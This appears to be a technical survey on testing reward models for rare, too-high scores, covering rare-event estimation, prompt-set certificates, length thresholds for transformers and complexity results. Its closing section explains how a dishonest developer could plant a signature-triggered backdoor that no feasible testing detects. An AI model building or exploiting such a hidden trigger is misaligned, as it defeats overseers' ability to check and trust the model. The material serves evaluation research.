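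A good new distribution must make inputs that cause the event more likely. Wu and Hilton built two methods for this. ITGIS uses gradients to adjust the probability of each token separately. MHIS takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, much as greedy coordinate gradient does. Both usually return zero if they find no input that causes the event.

Their third method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find such an input. It collects hidden states from n random inputs and splits each one into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder. Combining every part with every remainder produces n² artificial hidden states, about 4.3 billion for the full budget. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. QLD assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

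In Wu and Hilton's tests, both forms of importance sampling beat QLD, and QLD beat ordinary sampling. But their measure of error is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment and added a method based on multilevel splitting. The idea is to write a small probability as a product of larger ones:

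P(r > 8) = P(r > 2) × P(r > 4 | r > 2) × P(r > 6 | r > 4) × P(r > 8 | r > 6).

Suppose 10% of random answers score above 2. Of those, 5% score above 4. Of the answers above 4, 4% score above 6, and 2% of those score above 8. The share of random answers that score above 8 is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.000004, or one in 250,000. With 2,000 answers sampled at each level, the tester expects 200, 100, 80 and 40 of them to score above the next threshold. Ordinary sampling with 8,000 answers would probably find none above 8.

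The difficult part is getting 2,000 fresh answers that already score above 2, 4 or 6. The algorithm discards the answers below the current threshold, copies the remaining ones until there are 2,000 again, and makes many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes the score below the threshold. The adaptive version sets each threshold based on the scores, so a fixed share of answers is kept every time.

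Parulekar and Liu apply these changes to hidden states instead of text. They fit a statistical distribution to 65,536 real hidden states and use it to keep the altered ones realistic. Some altered states may still not correspond to any text.

Their loss function lets a user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−a) dt,

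which they multiply by q^(a − 2) so that the same relative error counts about equally for common and rare events. The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Ignoring ε, a = 1.5 gives a loss of about 3.0 whether an estimate is ten times too high or ten times too low. With a = 2, the loss is 1.4 for the overestimate and 6.7 for the underestimate. The table shows the average losses for models with one, two and four layers. Lower is better, but losses for different values of a are not comparable.

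| Method | a = 1.5 (1, 2, 4 layers) | a = 2 (1, 2, 4 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670; 20,500; 4,550 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8; 2,020; 857 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800; 338,000; 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000; 285,000; 279,000 |

Splitting does best when overestimates and underestimates count equally, although its lead on the two-layer model is negligible. QLD does best when underestimates count more, because it tends to overestimate. A tester worried about rare, harmful answers might therefore prefer QLD. It is also much faster, taking 1.3 seconds per estimate on the two-layer model compared with 408 seconds for splitting.

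In Parulekar and Liu's comparison, QLD outperforms both forms of importance sampling, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's result. The importance sampling methods often return estimates of zero, which Parulekar and Liu do not correct with a fitted formula. They also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

The "true" probabilities are uncertain too. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, 2^32 inputs contain only about four occurrences, so the typical error is 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model at a = 1.5. They describe their method as a way to estimate risk, not as certification, partly because its results depend on the distribution fitted to the hidden states. In a small test with hexadecimal inputs, replacing that distribution with a normal one raised the share of estimates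 that were too low by a factor of at least 1,000 from 8% to 92%.

### Using these methods on a reward model

These experiments all used small language models and a single output token. For a reward model, the event would be a score above a threshold, which is simpler in one way because the tester doesn't have to compare every token in the vocabulary. However, a reward model's final score is usually a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, and QLD's usual direction would put everything that affects this sum into one of its two parts. Recombining the parts would then produce no new scores, so QLD would give the same result as ordinary sampling. The tester would instead have to choose a direction that divides the score between the two parts and check that the parts are close to independent.

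Splitting can work directly on tokens. If every sequence of a given length is equally likely, the algorithm can replace a random token with another and accept the change whenever the score stays above the current threshold. It doesn't need a statistical model of hidden states, and every answer it finds is a real token sequence that scores above the threshold. If 40% of answers survive each level, it takes 18 levels to reach an event with a probability of one in ten million. With 2,000 three-token answers and 100 proposed changes to each answer per level, the algorithm computes 3.6 million scores, which takes about 12 minutes on a GPU that performs 320 trillion operations a second.

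The algorithm changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck as a search can, and its estimate will then be too low. A tester can check for this on a small vocabulary by comparing the estimate with the exact share from a complete run.

### Certificates over large sets of prompts

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a programming language for describing sets of prompts that are too large to run in full and certifying how language models behave on them. A Lumos program draws independent random prompts from the set, checks the model's response to each, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of acceptable responses. In one test, the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave safe driving advice at most 10% of the time in scenarios with a right turn in the rain.

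*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) combined sampling with partial enumeration. For each prompt, its program explores a language model's possible responses, always expanding the most probable unfinished one, and checks complete responses against a rule. Suppose responses with a total probability of 60% follow the rule, 15% break it and 25% remain unexplored. For that model and prompt, the true probability of following the rule must then lie between 60% and 85%, whatever the unexplored responses contain.

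They called a prompt risky if the upper limit was below 90%. For each of three tasks, they drew 300 prompts at random from a large set that combined ordinary requests with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. On the task about leaking email addresses, they found with 95% confidence that, for each of five language models, at least 42% of the prompts in the full set were risky. These results apply to responses of at most 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the others, at a temperature of 1.

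A tester could do something similar with a reward model by drawing 300 prompts at random from a larger set and scoring all 128,000 single-token answers to each one. At 13 seconds per prompt, this would take about 65 minutes. The result for each sampled prompt would be exact. If no single-token answer beat the reference answer on any of them, the tester could say with 95% confidence that such an answer exists for at most 1% of the prompts in the full set. Testing the full set would remove the sampling uncertainty and identify every prompt with a failure.

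A tester who reports many results also needs to distinguish confidence in each result from confidence in all of them together. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million random samples for each of 50 harmful prompts, with 99% confidence for each prompt separately. The paper doesn't claim 99% confidence that all 50 limits hold at once. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, at least one limit would be wrong about 39% of the time. For clean samples, allowing each prompt an error rate of 0.02% instead of 1% gives 99% confidence in all 50 limits and less than doubles each one, from about 4.6/n to 8.5/n.

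Certificates of this kind hold only for the distribution they were calculated on. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states that a new text generator, new sampling settings or a new mix of prompts requires a new calculation with labelled data from the new distribution. Reinforcement learning changes the text generator throughout training, so a failure rate measured on the starting model's answers doesn't carry over to the answers the reward model scores later. By contrast, a complete run is valid for every answer in its domain, however often the language model produces it, as long as the reward model and its setup don't change.

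## Whether results on short inputs extend to long ones

A complete run gives the score of every short answer it covers, but ordinary chatbot responses are often hundreds of tokens long. To draw conclusions about long responses from short ones, a tester needs a reason to expect that any fault in the long ones would also appear in a short one. Software testers work on a similar assumption, which has been proved for some simple machines. For transformers, the known guarantees are too weak to use, and others have been proved impossible.

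### The small-scope hypothesis

Bounded exhaustive testing relies on computer scientist Daniel Jackson's small-scope hypothesis, that most faults in a program cause a failure on some small input. If this is true, testing every input up to a small size should find a high proportion of the faults.

In *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing* (2005), Coppit, Yang and colleagues tested Galileo, a program NASA used to estimate how reliable complex systems are. Its inputs are fault trees, diagrams that show how component failures combine into a failure of the whole system. The researchers ran Galileo on every tree with up to five events and no added constraints, about 250,000 in all, and compared its answers with those of a simpler, slower program. The run took about a week.

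The study found eight faults in Galileo, another three in its specification, and three in the program used for comparison. One of Galileo's faults appeared in a tree with one gate and three components, where Galileo treated the system as failed although a spare part was still working. Earlier tests had missed this fault, partly because the wrong answer looked plausible.

Small inputs can evidently expose real faults, but the study can't show that they expose most faults, since nobody knows how many remained. Testing every tree with six events would have taken 355 years at the slower program's speed. Coppit and colleagues write that the tests left them less convinced of Galileo's correctness than they had wanted to be.

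Andrews, Zhang and Groce (2010), in *Comparing Automated Unit Testing Strategies*, planted faults in 16 data-structure classes from Java's standard library by making small changes, such as deleting a statement. This produced 435 faulty versions that at least one test could distinguish from the original. Each test was a sequence of method calls. Exhaustive testing went through all sequences of a given length in a fixed order, while random testing drew them at random.

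For faults that 1,000 random tests could find, exhaustive testing needed fewer tests than random testing in more than half of the cases when sequences had one to three calls, but random testing was usually faster from four calls on. Failing sequences tend to cluster, so a search in a fixed order can spend a long time in a region that contains none. The search can miss a failing test in its domain only if it stops before it finishes.

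Longer tests also fail more often. Suppose a program accepts ten possible calls and fails whenever call B directly follows call A. That pair appears in 1% of two-call sequences but in about 63% of 100-call sequences. A tester with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from random long inputs than from testing every short one.

The evidence is also mixed for answer-set programs, which state a problem as logical rules and leave a solver to find solutions. Small inputs expose a high proportion of errors in these programs, but the proportion varies between benchmarks and depends on having a suitable way to judge the outputs.

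### What programs have that a learned score lacks

The hypothesis is plausible for ordinary programs partly because a loop runs the same instructions on 300 items as on three, so small inputs can reach most of the code. Coppit and colleagues cite tests of Java's library in which the share of code executed rose quickly with input size and levelled off while the inputs were still small.

A transformer also reuses its weights at every position, but a tester learns much less from short inputs than with an ordinary program. Even a one-token answer passes through every layer of the network, yet testing it shows little about the model's behaviour on other inputs. A program often takes one of a few distinct paths, whereas a reward model adds up many contributions whose sizes depend on the whole text.

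A sequence of calls that crashes a program will also often crash it when more calls are added before or after. But in a reward model, a later token can cancel the effect of an earlier one, and many small effects can add up to an extreme score only in a long answer. In the earlier searches, one model's highest known score roughly doubled from one token to two, and one kind of gibberish scored very high only near its full length.

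A tester can check the hypothesis on a particular reward model by collecting long answers that score too high, deleting tokens from each one for as long as it still beats a reference answer, and recording how short it gets. If most of the answers shrink to one or two tokens, testing every short answer would probably catch similar faults. The gibberish result suggests that some answers would not shrink this far, although the researchers only cut tokens from the end.

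### A completeness threshold for simple machines

A completeness threshold is a length C such that a property true of all inputs up to length C is true of all inputs. The classic example concerns finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and accept or reject the string according to the state they end in. If two automata with n and m states agree on all strings shorter than n + m, they agree on all strings.

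The proof combines the n + m states of both machines into one collection. Two states are in the same group at stage k if every string of up to k symbols gives the same verdict from both.

1. At stage 0 there are at most two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. If there is only one, the machines always agree.
2. Moving to the next stage can split groups but never merge them, because it only adds strings that could tell two states apart.
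3. If one stage splits nothing, no later stage does. Two states share a group at stage k + 1 exactly when they shared one at stage 0 and every symbol takes them to states that share one at stage k. Unchanged groups therefore stay unchanged.
4. There can be at most n + m groups. Starting from two, the splitting must stop by stage n + m − 2.

If the two starting states are still in the same group at that stage, no string of any length separates them. So testing strings of up to n + m − 2 symbols is enough.

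This limit can't be lowered in general. Suppose one machine has 1,001 states and accepts strings containing at least 1,000 copies of the letter a, while another has a single state and rejects everything. Both reject every string of up to 999 symbols, but the first accepts a string of 1,000 a's, whose length is exactly n + m − 2.

Every combination of model and claim has a completeness threshold. If the claim is true for all inputs, any length is a threshold, and if it is false, the length of the shortest counterexample is one. But a tester who doesn't know whether the claim is true can't find a threshold this way, and has to derive one from something measurable, such as the number of states.

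### Thresholds for transformers

A transformer's memory grows with the input, so it doesn't have a small fixed set of states. Whether anyone can calculate a threshold for it depends largely on how it rounds numbers.

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) give an explicit length threshold for transformers that round every result to one of a finite set of numbers and have no positional encoding, the information that tells a network where each token stands. Under these two restrictions, what a network can distinguish about its past changes in only one direction. They therefore describe the comparison between two transformers as an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. The longest path through this automaton limits the length of the shortest input on which the two transformers disagree.

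They calculate two upper limits for this path, and the smaller one serves as the threshold. One is the binomial coefficient

C₁ = (rL + v choose v),

where L is the number of layers in the larger model, v is the vocabulary size and r is a constant that depends on the number format. With 32 layers and 128,000 tokens, C₁ is about 10^128 even if r is only 1. The other limit grows with the number of representable values raised to the power of the attention head's size plus one. For a 16-bit format and heads of 128 numbers, it exceeds 10^600. The true threshold could be much smaller, since the researchers prove only that the path's length must grow at least linearly with the number of layers and the number of representable values.

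Henry and colleagues also study models trained to match a target on random strings of up to K symbols. Their guarantee for longer strings requires a number of samples proportional to 1/a, where a is the probability that K random draws, each with a 1/v chance of success, produce at least C successes. With two symbols (v = 2) and a threshold of C = 10, a is 1/1,024 at K = 10 and about 0.59 at K = 20, so doubling K cuts the required number of samples by a factor of about 600. As in the Java experiments, longer inputs can help far more than additional short ones.

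Rounding inside the attention calculation is crucial. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that if transformers round there too, two that agree on every input up to a threshold length also agree on all longer inputs. This threshold is exponential in the size of the networks, and in the worst case no shorter one is enough. For example, a one-layer network with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2^p copies of a particular letter. It rejects every string shorter than 2^p, so tests on those strings can't distinguish it from a network that rejects everything.

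If the precision inside attention can grow with the length of the input, no program can calculate a threshold for every such transformer, even with only two layers. Yang and colleagues prove this by turning equations into transformers. To represent x × y = z, a string starts with n copies of the letter x and continues with m rounds, each containing n copies of z and one y, along with some marker letters, so the string contains n × m copies of z in total. Attention can compare these counts, so a two-layer transformer can accept exactly the strings that follow the pattern. Chaining these patterns can represent any polynomial equation in whole numbers.

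The resulting transformer accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. If a program could calculate a threshold for every such transformer, it could determine whether any equation has a solution by trying all strings up to that length. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can determine this for all equations, so no program can calculate the threshold for every such transformer.

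Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived finite limits for some one- and two-layer transformers. The results don't conflict, because these transformers also have a limit on how sharply some of their calculations can respond to a change in input.

### Whether any input reaches a given score

A tester may only want to know whether any input to a single network scores at least c. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, 2024) studied how hard this is to decide for transformer encoders, which read a whole text and return one number. They ask whether an encoder T has some input w with T(w) = 1, and note that their results also hold for T(w) ≥ c with any fraction c.

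| Networks and inputs | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| idealised encoders, inputs of any length | undecidable |
| the same, with precision growing with the logarithm of the length | undecidable |
| inputs of at most n tokens, n written as n marks | NP-complete |
| inputs of at most n tokens, n written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| fixed-width numbers, repeating positional encoding | decidable, in NEXPTIME |
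| fixed-width numbers, any positional encoding | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

"Undecidable" means that no program gives the right answer for every network in the class. Sälzer and colleagues prove undecidability using a puzzle in which tiles must fill a staircase of any size so that all neighbours match. The input lists the tiles row by row. The network's first two layers work out each tile's row and column, the third compares each tile with its neighbours, and the fourth combines the results. The network returns 1 exactly when the tiling is valid. No program can decide for every set of tiles whether a valid tiling exists, so no program can decide for every such network whether it ever returns 1.

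With a limit of n tokens on input length, a program can try every input, so the problem becomes decidable. A problem is in NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution, and NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP. The length-limited problem is in NP if n is written as n marks, because an input of n tokens is then about as long as the description of the problem, and a program can quickly check it by running the network.

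In binary, a limit of a million tokens takes only twenty digits to write, so a candidate input can be exponentially longer than the description. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP, but the running time is measured against the twenty digits rather than the million tokens.

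Sälzer and colleagues prove that if a network with fixed-width numbers and a repeating positional encoding accepts any input, it also accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the network's size. Because there are so few distinct values, a very long input must contain sections that a tester can remove without changing the result. That maximum length is a completeness threshold for the claim that the network accepts nothing.

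These encoders differ from real reward models in how their attention works. The hardness proofs use hardmax attention, which gives all its weight to the highest-scoring positions. Real models normally use softmax, which spreads the weight over all positions, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the same results hold for softmax. Their construction also lets a token attend to later ones, while most reward models come from language models in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones.

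Unlike the models in the undecidability results, a real reward model has a fixed number format and a maximum input length. That maximum is a completeness threshold, so the undecidability results don't apply. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 10^41,838 sequences of 8,192 tokens. The hardness results describe the worst networks in a class, so they don't prove that a particular trained model needs this much work.

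### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many computer scientists took NP-hardness as a sign that a problem needs exponential time. They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, each with up to three alternatives. The hypothesis was that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(εn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed ε above zero.

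OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms whose running time, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, summarise it, is

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, so NP-hardness alone no longer suggests exponential running time. It still suggests that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, because whether P equals NP remains open.

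Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a hypothesis from 1990, which they call the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis, and under it many earlier lower bounds still hold with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, so most problems that looked very hard still look very hard.

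The algorithms are also far too slow to use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the best earlier ones. Even after his improvements, the threshold is about 2^420 clauses for counting solutions to formulas with as many clauses as variables. For general 3-SAT, he estimates it at 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

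Translating a reward model into 3-SAT would also add far more work than the new algorithms save. The usual translation adds a variable for every logic gate in the calculation. An 8-billion-parameter model performs 16 billion operations per token, so at 100 gates per operation, one token needs 1.6 trillion variables. Specifying a three-token answer takes only about 51 bits, so scoring all 2^51 answers would be far faster than running a 3-SAT algorithm on trillions of variables.

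A much smaller increase in the number of variables can also cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) covers problems on networks of n points where the chosen points must be connected. A natural translation of these problems uses about n log n variables. With that many variables, the exponent in the new running time grows faster than n, so the algorithm is no longer subexponential in n.

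### Backdoors that feasible testing can't find

The faults discussed so far have been accidental. Coppit and colleagues point out that an adversary can plant a fault beyond any size limit. With cryptography, an adversary can also hide a fault from testers who try inputs of the right length.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how to plant a backdoor using digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature for a new message should take an infeasible amount of computation.

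They deal with classifiers, but the same idea works for a network that returns a score. A dishonest developer starts with an ordinary reward model r and adds a calculation that treats one part of each input x as a message m and another part as a signature s:

r′(x) = B if s is a valid signature for m, and r′(x) = r(x) otherwise,

where B is a very high score. The developer can sign a message and insert the signature into an answer to trigger the high score. On all other inputs, the two models return the same number.

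Any input on which r′ and r differ must contain a valid signature, so a tester who finds such an input has forged a signature without the secret key. Any feasible method of finding these inputs would break the signature scheme. This argument applies to random sampling and to every search that uses only the model's outputs, including one that adapts to earlier scores. It holds even if the tester can compare r′ with a trusted copy of r.

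A 512-bit signature that triggers a backdoor fits into about 31 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. Scoring every answer of up to three tokens would give accurate results for both the backdoored model and the clean one but show no difference between them. Scoring every 31-token answer would reveal the backdoor but is infeasible.

The guarantee assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and read the scores. Someone who inspects the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues give another construction for that case, in which the developer tampers with the random numbers used to build the network. This backdoor stays hidden even from people who have all the weights and the training data. The construction applies to simple networks with a random first layer, and the paper doesn't extend it to transformers.

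Both constructions depend on unproven assumptions. Secure signatures exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. If P equals NP, one-way functions don't exist. The new 3-SAT algorithms don't settle whether P equals NP, and at the sizes Majdoddin calculated they pose no practical threat to signatures.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain structured lattice problems. The attack does not break ML-DSA, a US signature standard meant to resist quantum computers. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. They did not name the algorithms, but said the newer US standards were unaffected.

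The signature construction works with any signature scheme, so a developer could replace a broken scheme with another. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes long and would take about 1,140 tokens, which fits into the input of many reward models. The construction that hides a backdoor from people who have the weights relies on a problem called continuous learning with errors. The evidence that this problem is hard comes from general lattices, so Anthropic's attack on structured lattices doesn't directly undermine that evidence.
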